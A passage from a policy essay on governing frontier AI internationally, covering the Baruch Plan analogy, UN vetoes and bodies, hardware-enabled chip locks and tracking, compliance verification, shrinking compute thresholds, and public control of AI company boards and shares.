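Certification applies to whole countries, so withdrawing it from the United States over one dangerous run would punish every American AI company and deprive the other members of American models. The run would probably have finished before the bans had any effect. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key market left, others might follow. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a government could exempt a project by putting it under military control.

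### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed much stronger controls than any of these schemes. A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, had asked a group of advisers under David Lilienthal how the world could prevent a nuclear arms race. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* rejected a ban that relied on inspections alone. The same plants could make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so an inspector would have to guess what the owner intended. The advisers wanted an international authority to control the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants itself. Nobody else could then legitimately operate one, so finding a plant run by anyone else would be enough to prove a violation.

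An AI licensing agency would bring back a problem that the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy tried to avoid, the difficulty of telling permitted activity from forbidden activity. A licensed data center looks much the same from the outside whether it is running an approved model or training a forbidden one. The proposed MAGIC consortium, which would have a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI, is closer to the 1946 plan.

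Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission that June. He added severe penalties for violations and insisted that no country could use a veto to protect itself from them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working.

The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, and its representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months. He also refused to give up the veto. At the end of December the Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it had no power to put the plan into effect. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution endorsing the plan. The General Assembly approved it that November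 by 40 votes to 6, but it was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The order of steps was probably a bigger obstacle than the veto. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreigners while the United States still had the only bombs, and trust an authority in which America's friends had most of the votes. It was also already working hard on its own bomb, so perhaps no version of the plan could have succeeded. Acheson thought the punishment clause was a mistake. Punishing a great power would mean war whatever the treaty said about vetoes, and the clause gave Moscow another reason to refuse.

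China would face a similar choice today. An agency without vetoes would ask China to open its data centers while the United States kept a seven-to-one lead in compute. MIRI's proposal avoids this problem by giving China a veto, but China could then block any attempt to punish it.

### The veto in the Security Council

States agreed to much less when they approved the IAEA's founding statute in 1956. The agency inspects plants but does not own them, and when it finds a violation it can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, and its decisions bind every UN member.

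The Council has 15 members. A decision of this kind needs nine votes, and it fails if any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) votes against it. A permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. A licensing agency that relied on the Council could therefore punish Kenya for an illegal training run, but not the United States, China, or any country that either chose to protect. Abolishing the veto would take an amendment to the UN Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

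The IAEA has managed fairly well under this rule because the five permanent members all have nuclear weapons and share an interest in keeping other countries from getting them. Trager and colleagues doubt that these five countries agree as much about AI, so they are unsure whether the organisation they propose should belong to the UN. They see some common ground, since none of the five wants a global catastrophe or wants small groups to gain powerful AI.

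A treaty could bypass the Security Council by giving the agency its own penalties, such as an order to stop selling chips to the violator. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so a country that expected to be outvoted could stay out, which would protect it just as well as a veto.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Nothing the UN has created for AI so far can stop a training run. The General Assembly set up two bodies on 26 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews research and reports on it every year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss policy.

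More than 2,600 people were candidates for the Panel's 40 seats. The UN's technology office and two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, reviewed the candidates, according to Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 names to the General Assembly. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not formally represent their governments.

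The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel a major overreach of the UN's mandate and complained that its selection had been opaque. She also refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Such strong opposition to a group that only writes reports suggests that Washington would fight a licensing agency much harder.

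The Panel could still supply such an agency with independent evidence, and it has been willing to give unwelcome advice. In September 2026 it warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", as Aguirre reports.

### Votes, people and chips

The General Assembly gives every state one vote, and its resolutions on AI used to attract almost no opposition. It adopted the first unanimously in March 2024, although Asia Business Daily's *UN General Assembly Adopts First AI-Related Resolution* notes that such resolutions are not legally binding. Later that year an Assembly committee approved a draft on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

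That agreement had ended by November 2026, when another committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI by only 79 votes to 57. The draft covers non-military AI and supports the Panel and the Dialogue. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports Russia's delegate as saying that it also stressed the need to prevent a few companies and states from monopolising AI. Among the opponents, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the United States thought the text favoured particular technologies, the EU thought it prejudged a separate UN process, and Canada's objections were mainly procedural. The dispute was therefore partly about the wording and partly about Russia's authorship. The full Assembly was due to vote on the draft in December.

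The result would look very different if votes were weighted by population or by AI compute. China, India and Brazil were among the 79, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), and those three countries have more than a third of the world's people. But the losing side included the United States, which has about 72% of the AI compute.

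A licensing agency that gave each state one vote would have this problem with every important application. The 97 least populous UN members form a majority of the Assembly but have only about 4% of the world's people. They could refuse a training run in Texas or approve one in Shanghai, and the government concerned would probably ignore them. Most of them have no large clusters of their own, so a strict limit would have little effect on them at home. But their citizens would share the danger if a run went badly wrong, which is the best argument for giving them a vote.

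Votes in proportion to compute would be no better, because the United States could pass anything under a two-thirds rule without an ally. If the agency required majorities of both states and compute, neither small states nor the United States could pass a decision alone. But the United States could still block every decision, while China, with about 10% of the compute, could block none, so China would have much the same reason to refuse as the Soviet Union had in 1946.

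### The appeals of September 2026

World leaders came closer to asking for an agency when they met in New York in September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), launched by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

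The institution could call a meeting about a dangerous model, but the appeal mentions no power to prevent anyone from training it, which makes the proposal far weaker than licensing. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also prefers the IAEA model but would consider a body outside the UN so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of the UN's name. It adds that Støre hopes the smaller G7 and G20 groups will take up the subject.

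Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain and France as notable absentees. These are four of the Security Council's five permanent members. The signatories have some influence over hardware through ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, but the appeal doesn't suggest using it.

President Trump told the Assembly the next day that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, as The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports. When the Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted governments to build their own expertise instead. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation.

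The heads of the AI companies asked for more than the American government did, but not for licensing. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei's requests included a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, better verification and a system for reporting serious incidents. Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco shouldn't make the most important decisions alone, but he didn't propose a body that could overrule them.

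### China's own organisation

In July 2025 China's Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. The proposal focused on sharing technology, coordinating rules and helping poorer countries use AI, and it gave the organisation no power to refuse a training run.

This fits China's position at the UN, where it supports regulation and accuses unnamed major powers of using monopolies to preserve their technological lead. An organisation that spreads AI more widely would help China and many developing countries, but it could also increase the number of places able to train dangerous models. The United States would almost certainly stay out of a body based in Shanghai, given its reaction to the Panel. China's general support for regulation at the UN doesn't commit it to limiting its own developers,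 but if it decided to do so, it could still use the organisation to negotiate common limits with other countries.

### Thirteen years to start drafting

The UN's talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, show how long binding rules can take. Governments agreed to discuss these weapons in 2013. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing rules, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, from The Science Diplomat. Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. 72news.ru described the outcome as a postponement until 2028.

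These talks work by consensus, so any participating state can hold them up. They also concern weapons that several armies want, and Trager and colleagues expect civilian rules to be easier to agree on. Civil aviation is an encouraging case, because governments negotiated its founding convention in about five weeks in 1944 and it took effect in 1947. But the United States hosted that conference and wanted it to succeed.

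The UN can also move quickly when it is only creating an advisory body. The Scientific Panel went from a resolution to its first published brief in 13 months.

Even two years would be a long time to wait for rules on training runs. If the largest AI data center keeps doubling in capacity every seven months, it will grow about elevenfold while the weapons experts write their text. Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, criticised the September appeal on these grounds in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argues that a worldwide agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already use existing laws, including those against hacking, to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. Prosecutions might well make companies more careful about containing their models, but they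 would come after the harm and would not give anyone outside the company a say in whether a training run should start.

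## Chips that need several signatures, and the problem of checking compliance

A treaty or a licensing law works only if developers obey it. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests building a veto into AI chips, which would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new permission every week.

He treats this as a fallback and would rather start by making the people who use, offer and develop AI legally liable for the damage it causes. He admits that liability does little to restrain armed forces, which he thinks are the most likely source of a disastrous superintelligence. If he became convinced that stronger measures were needed, he would want the ability to cut the available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two while people prepared.

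### How a chip would check a signature

A digital signature lets anyone check who approved a message, but only the signer can produce it. The signer keeps one number secret (the private key) and publishes others (the public key).

RSA, a widely used method, works with very large numbers, but the steps are the same with small ones. If the public key is 33 and 3, and the private key is 7, the signer signs the message "4" by calculating 4⁷ = 16,384 and dividing by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by calculating 16³ = 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves the original message, 4. A forger would need the private key, 7, which is easy to find after factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers with more than 600 digits because they are extremely hard to factor.

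In Buterin's scheme, the manufacturer would add a small security chip holding the public keys of the three bodies. Each week the bodies would sign a message such as "chips may run until 12 December". The security chip would check the signatures and the date, and the AI chip would stop if any of the three signatures were missing.

A body could stop Buterin's chips by not signing, whereas someone would have to activate the kill switches in Intelsat for AGI.

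### Three signatures or two

Buterin wants all three signatures, a rule called 3 of 3. Other rules would distribute power very differently:

| Rule | Who can keep the chips running | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Any one body | All three together |
| 2 of 3 | Any two bodies | Any two bodies |
| 3 of 3 | All three together | Any one body |

If the chips need signatures from k of n bodies, any k bodies can keep the chips running, and any n − k + 1 can stop them.

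Buterin says at least one body should have no military ties, but he doesn't name the three or say who would appoint their leaders. Suppose they were an American agency, a Chinese agency and an international group of scientists. If the chips needed all three signatures, China could shut down every locked chip in the United States, but only by shutting down its own too. If they needed only two, China would need the scientists' support to do that. But the two governments could also keep the chips running without the scientists' signature, which would remove the only non-governmental check on them.

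The 3 of 3 rule is also fragile. If each body failed to sign in one week out of 1,000 because of a technical fault or a legal dispute, the chance of at least one accidental worldwide shutdown in a year would be

1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶ ≈ 14%

With 2 of 3 it would be about 0.02%. The bodies could reduce accidents by signing permissions that lasted a month, but then a dangerous training run could continue for up to a month after they decided to stop it. Even a week is rather long, since Colossus 2 could complete a run of Grok 4's size in less time.

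### One permission for every chip

The weekly message would contain no serial numbers, so the same signatures would work on every chip. Once the bodies had published the signatures, anyone could copy them, so the bodies couldn't approve one company while refusing another, and a government couldn't exempt its own army. Buterin sees this as the main advantage over a law ordering data centers to close, because legislators can always add exceptions.

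The three bodies could still collude by sending the signatures privately to a few favoured owners. To prevent this, Buterin suggests the chips could also require proof that the signatures were published on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain jointly.

This equality would seriously harm ordinary users. The approvers couldn't stop a training run without also stopping a hospital's diagnostic model, because both would depend on the same three signatures. Most chatbots, translation services and coding assistants that run in data centers would stop too. Supporters of other pauses argue that people could keep using today's models, but most people couldn't under Buterin's scheme.

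Buterin replies that having the ability to pause would do developers little harm until a critical moment. That is probably right, but it also makes the scheme a poor way to approve individual training runs. A body with moderate doubts about one run could stop it only by shutting down most of the world's AI, so it would probably sign.

The lock would also take years to become effective, because only new chips would have it. If the world's AI compute doubled every year and every new chip had the lock, older chips would still provide 10% of the total after 3.3 years and 1% after 6.6 years. Buterin deliberately excludes consumer hardware because he doesn't want kill switches in people's laptops.

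### Chips with rules that governments can change

A more selective lock would let governments block a large training run and leave everything else running. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that handles all data going in and out. If somebody opened the case, a sensor would trigger the deletion of the secret keys inside, and could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

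They call these devices flexHEGs. The devices could produce signed statements about a computation, for example that a developer trained a model with fewer than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number or the code. They could also enforce rules. The second processor could block any run above a compute threshold unless several governments had signed a permission for it, which would build MIRI's mutual vetoes into the hardware.

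The power to change the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest an arrangement with different requirements for changing the rules and for keeping them:

- Every approver, probably a major state or bloc, must sign any new set of rules.
- Each set expires after a period such as three months, and a chip without a valid set locks.
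- A majority of the approvers can extend the existing set.

If a majority can approve an extension, no single state can shut down everybody's chips by refusing to agree to new rules. Requiring unanimity for new rules protects each approver from rules aimed at it, but Aarne and Petrie concede that the rules could then be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver would accept. Smaller states could share one approver's vote.

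Aarne and Petrie also consider letting any k of n votes change the rules. A state could then block a change on its own only if it held at least n − k + 1 votes (they say n − k, which is one too few). If six of nine votes were needed, for example, it would have to hold four. The other states could outvote a state with fewer and slow down a type of chip that only its companies used. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto.

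Aarne and Petrie propose a permanent set of minimum rights for chips whose rules expire, such as the right to run small computations and approved models. A veto over training would then leave a hospital's diagnostic model running, which would remove the worst feature of Buterin's scheme. They expect this fallback to be very hard to build into early versions.

They worry more that one state will secretly learn to defeat the locks on its own chips and then refuse to sign any change to the rules, while every other state remains bound. They therefore think an agreement would probably be more stable if the hardware only reported what chips are doing instead of enforcing rules, because the other states could respond as soon as they detected cheating.

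### How close the hardware is

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEGs as conceptual and recommends working on simpler mechanisms at the same time. These include licences that a chip can check offline and "fixed sets", which are groups of chips that can exchange data quickly only with one another. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but say that strong physical security and good checking methods could take several years to develop.

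Little money has gone into this work. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024. That is roughly 1/9,000 of Epoch AI's estimate of what Amazon's New Carlisle data center cost.

Rival governments would also have to trust the same device. Each would fear that the other had hidden a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two security processors, one made by each bloc, and locking the chip whenever their outputs differ. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in 1,000, their chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices would be

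1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and they would almost certainly catch a batch of 100,000, enough for a very large training cluster. But a thief may need only one altered device to copy a model's weights, and the inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of finding that one. Random testing would therefore do much more to enforce limits on training than to keep models from being stolen.

The United States may first require something much simpler. The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, would make chipmakers track where their advanced chips are. It would not disable a chip found in the wrong place (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026). Congressman Bill Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill requiring each advanced chip to verify an operating licence before it connects. Reuters reported on an earlier plan of his to stop unlicensed chips from starting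 up. If the US government alone issued the licences, this would be a 1 of 1 system, and China would have good reason to avoid such chips.

### Tracking chips

Knowing a chip's location is only part of checking compliance with an agreement. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between verifying where a chip is, who is using it, and what they are using it for.

Location is the easiest to check. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. A chip that replies that fast to a server in Singapore can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

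*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that such a system is affordable, though not cheap. It proposes combining the system with physical inspections and having a certified third party run the servers. It predicts that tracking will produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns of significant shortcomings that others have paid too little attention to.

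Industry lobbyists have been more pessimistic than the engineers seem to be. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's representatives privately told Foster that of course they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster admits they put nothing in writing. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, says working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips.

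At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers just over 100,000 chips, which is probably about 1% of the world's AI compute at most. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen.

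Even perfect tracking would not reveal who is using a chip or for what. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. A chip can therefore be where the law allows while somebody else uses it. A separate bill would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals.

### Finding undeclared sites

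Tracking also misses chips that never entered the system. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but had located the buildings for only 15% of them. Its catalogue of sites has since grown to cover 44% of the world's AI compute.

The search becomes much harder as the threshold falls. The same paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit. But it estimates that between 1,325 and 30,000 have room for at least 1,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 290 days. These counts leave out sites disguised as something else. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide a cluster on the seabed, and whether heat, sound or cameras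 would reveal it.

If governments could monitor every new chip from the factory onwards, they would need to search for hidden clusters only once, when the agreement began. This looks like the most promising approach because very few companies make leading AI chips, though it can't recover chips that smugglers have already moved.

A government could also claim that some of its chips had been lost, which Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem". If the chips used hardware licences, the other parties could cancel the licences of those reported lost, and an honest government would lose nothing by agreeing.

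### Checking what declared chips are doing

After inspectors locate a cluster, they still have to find out whether it is training a forbidden model. One method in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) is to rerun a computation and check whether it matches the developer's account.

They wouldn't have to repeat all of it. If the developer saved the state of the model at 1,000 points during training, inspectors could choose 50 of the stretches between those points at random and rerun them. Suppose the developer had lied about 5% of the stretches. The inspectors would catch at least one lie with probability

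1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Checking a 90-day run on 100,000 chips would take 5% of the original compute, or about 5,000 chips working for 90 days. It would also require the code and data, which companies and governments want to keep secret. Cryptographers know how to prove facts about a computation without revealing it, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls these methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

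Rerunning declared work also can't show what the other chips were doing, so inspectors would have to account for all the chips' time. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Brundage (2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If the six were fully independent and each had a 30% chance of revealing a particular violation, together they would have an 88% chance of revealing it. Brundage thinks states could eventually verify compliance with rules for clusters of thousands of chips, but says that doing so confidently would first require significant technical progress.

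AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is much more optimistic, arguing that inspectors working inside laboratories and data centers, with access to digital records and the right to question staff, could already make an unapproved run extremely difficult to hide. The disagreement is partly about who might cheat. A company that lets inspectors in would find it very hard to hide a run using most of its chips, but Scher and Thiergart assume that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

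Intelligence agencies would have to look for that kind of cheating. Aarne and Petrie expect them to search for secret clusters and report what they find to an international body, much as they do for nuclear programmes. A ban on research would depend on these agencies even more, since a researcher with a new idea may need few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such a ban, including ways to find covert projects, but ranks the methods by informal judgement.

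Imperfect checks may be enough if they are fast. Aarne and Petrie give keeping an agreement a value of 1, winning an AI race a value of W, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe a value of 0. If an unrestricted race has a probability d of ending in catastrophe, and the first side to cheat otherwise wins with probability p, then cheating doesn't pay as long as

W × (1 − d) × p < 1

With W = 1.5 and d = 10%, p has to stay below 74% (rounded to 75% in the paper). Quick detection keeps p close to 50% because the other side can start racing almost immediately. But the limit is sensitive to how much leaders value victory, and would fall to 56% if W were 2. The model also assumes that the two sides are evenly matched. Because of its lead in compute, an American government might expect a better than 50% chance of winning even if China detected its violation immediately.

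### A threshold that shrinks

All of these checks depend on the rule still identifying dangerous models. Any fixed compute threshold, including MIRI's ceiling, would become less effective as better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with less compute.

Take a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today, and assume that better algorithms reduce this by a factor of three every year, the rate that MIRI's paper uses. After t years the same ability would take 10²⁷ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP. The table shows how many Grace Blackwell chips a developer would need to train it in 90 days, using the first section's assumptions about speed and power:

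| Years from now | FLOP needed | Chips | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 129,000 | 257 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 43,000 | 86 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 14,000 | 29 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1,600 | 3 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 530 | 1 |

The run would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP after about two years and one month, and below 10²⁵ after a little over four years. Detection would fail sooner, because within a year the cluster would draw less than 100 megawatts, the level below which Epoch AI finds sites harder to locate. Newer chips would make the cluster even smaller.

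To keep up, the approvers would have to lower the threshold by about 24% every three months. Under Aarne and Petrie's arrangement, each cut would need every approver's signature, while a majority could extend the old limit. One state could therefore weaken the limit by refusing to sign, as under MIRI's agreement. The approvers could avoid this by agreeing at the start on a schedule of automatic cuts, but they would have to guess the rate of progress.

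Buterin calls his scheme a stopgap for a similar reason. He expects that anything possible on a supercomputer will be possible on a laptop five years later. For a training run that takes 100,000 chips today, algorithms and hardware together would have to improve at least tenfold every year. Algorithms alone, improving threefold a year, would give only a 243-fold gain in five years, so he is probably too pessimistic about the largest runs.

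### Training in several places

Developers can also divide a run among several sites. The 129,000 chips in the first row could occupy 20 buildings, each with about 6,400 chips drawing about 13 megawatts. A threshold on total compute would still apply, but inspectors would have to find 20 ordinary-looking data centers and show that they were working together.

A developer who spreads training across cities has to use slower connections than those inside a building. Methods that need fewer exchanges would make this easier, which is why MIRI's draft restricts research on them. Hardware could make it harder, because the minimum rights that Aarne and Petrie propose would apply only to small clusters with limited network connections, and chips linked across many sites would lose them.

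### Computation after training

A model can also become more capable without further training. Its developer can let it reason for longer, have it generate many answers and select the best, or connect it to tools and let it work through a task in steps. All of this is inference, the computation a finished model does when people use it.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that none of the compute thresholds he reviews, including the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, accounts for inference. In his example, an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model did much more computation for each answer, which would put that model below the EU threshold.

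The developer then needs extra compute for every answer. Suppose each hard question takes an extra 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 17 minutes of one Grace Blackwell chip's time. The 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP saved in training would equal the extra compute for about 100 million such answers. A popular public service could reach that number quickly, but a small secret project might never do so. The threshold would thus be weakest against the small secret project, a user that the parties to an agreement should worry about most.

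Governments could also regulate inference by requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are, as some proposals already do for large training runs. Ansari points out that this would be harder, because a cloud company has few customers training large models but receives enormous numbers of automated requests from people using them. Looking at individual requests would also intrude much more on users' privacy.

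Some users wouldn't need a cloud company because, as Gomes (2026) describes in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, they can download small models and run them on their own machines. He cites estimates that the price of inference at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Removing a model's safeguards takes so little computation that no plausible threshold would cover it. Gomes would rather use hardware like flexHEGs to check how people run open models than try to stop the distribution of those models. Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting new models so that only approved devices could run them, but this wouldn't help with models people have already downloaded.

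Buterin's cruder lock has an advantage here because it stops both training and inference and needs no threshold, but it would also stop harmless uses.

Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that 15 build on technology already in commercial use. The ratings are mostly one person's judgements, although a second reviewer checked seven and agreed on five. He expects the methods he calls "near-term" to take two or three years to put in place, and those needing more research to take five to ten. None of the 20 would be adequate against a capable state running its own models, and their readiness generally depends on the cooperation of the company operating the model.

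## Control through company boards and shares

Many checks on how a company uses its chips depend on the company's cooperation, which its board of directors can order. The board can also forbid a training run, and it needs no treaty, licence or new kind of chip to do so. Several proposals would therefore change who sits on AI companies' boards, or who owns the shares that carry the right to elect directors.

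### A public majority on the board

Abdul El-Sayed, a former public health official, published one such plan in June 2026 while running for the US Senate in Michigan. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* would have the public appoint or elect "50%+1" of the directors of every frontier AI company. Each company would have to become a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would have to give up their controlling interests in AI developers, and public directors could not go back to work for a major technology company. El-Sayed won the seat in November, according to AP's *Progressive Democrat Abdul El-Sayed wins Michigan Senate race*.

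The plan doesn't specify who would appoint the directors, who could vote for them or how long they would serve. It also doesn't require a board vote before a training run. Executives normally decide on training runs, so the public directors would first have to insist that the board vote on large ones.

Even then, a bare majority of public directors would be a weak check. Suppose the public chooses five directors on a nine-member board and shareholders choose four. The shareholders' directors always support a profitable run, and the public directors judge as well as the experts in the earlier example, each approving 30% of unsafe runs and 80% of safe ones. Under simple majority rule, a profitable run needs only one public director's vote, so an unsafe one goes ahead with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

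| Votes needed, of nine | Public directors who must agree | Unsafe runs approved | Safe runs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 2 | 47% | 99% |
| 7 | 3 | 16% | 94% |

Seven votes works much better because it amounts to requiring a majority of the public directors. A company's charter could simply state that requirement.

### Equinor, utility commissions and the Federal Reserve

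El-Sayed argues that public control of this kind has precedents, but each of his three examples supports only part of the plan.

Norway influences the board of the energy company Equinor through the 67% of the shares it owns, so Equinor is a precedent for public ownership. It isn't an entirely reassuring one, because Norway earns a great deal from Equinor's oil and hasn't used its shares to stop the drilling.

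State utility commissions can refuse to approve a new power plant, which is fairly similar to refusing a training run. But commissioners regulate from outside and don't sit on the utility's board, so they are a better precedent for a licensing agency than for board control.

None of the three examples has a publicly chosen majority running a company that private investors own. The Federal Reserve comes closest, since six of the nine directors at each of its 12 regional banks must represent the public. However, commercial banks elect three of those six, so public officials appoint only a third of each board.

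### Half of every company

Senator Bernie Sanders's plan, which El-Sayed supports, would make large AI companies issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half of every class of their stock. Sanders introduced it in the US Senate in June 2026 as the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue, including those that own data centers or make AI chips. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate those from their AI business.

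Among developers, the bill covers those whose models were trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The Treasury would adjust this threshold every year as training became more efficient, which would keep it from gradually losing its effect.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. The President would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and three from lists submitted by the Speaker of the House. No more than four members could belong to one party. Members would serve five years, and the President could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. The bill doesn't set a voting rule for the commission, so presumably four votes would be enough to make a decision, and one party could hold all four.

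Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the commission would use its votes to block harmful decisions. Half the votes would be enough to block a shareholder resolution but not to pass one. If the fund also got half the seats on a ten-member board, a vote on a training run could tie five to five. A tied motion fails, so the outcome would depend on whether the board had to vote to start the run or to halt it.

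A common owner could in principle slow every American developer at once, so that none would gain by racing ahead. Sanders's bill seems to rule this out. It bars the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in ways that coordinate their competitive conduct, and a joint pause in training would probably count as coordination. The clause protects customers from a government cartel, but an exception for safety would make the commission far more useful.

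### Small stakes and golden shares

Other plans would give the public a share of the profits but very little control. According to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman has floated the idea that leading AI companies should each give 5% of their equity to a public fund. With 5% of the votes, the fund couldn't stop a training run.

The Trump administration has already acquired stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Its stake in U.S. Steel is a "golden share", which lets the government veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in each AI developer could also let the government veto large training runs. This would control training much more directly than owning half of each company, and would cost much less, but if the terms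 followed those for U.S. Steel, the veto would belong to the President.

### Open Global Investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would spread ownership around the world instead of giving it to one government. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a model with five elements:

1. People, investment funds and governments in many countries can buy shares in the companies developing AGI.
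2. Legal protections and government promises make it hard for any state to seize the companies.
3. The companies strengthen their own governance, for example with more frequent board meetings and better internal oversight.
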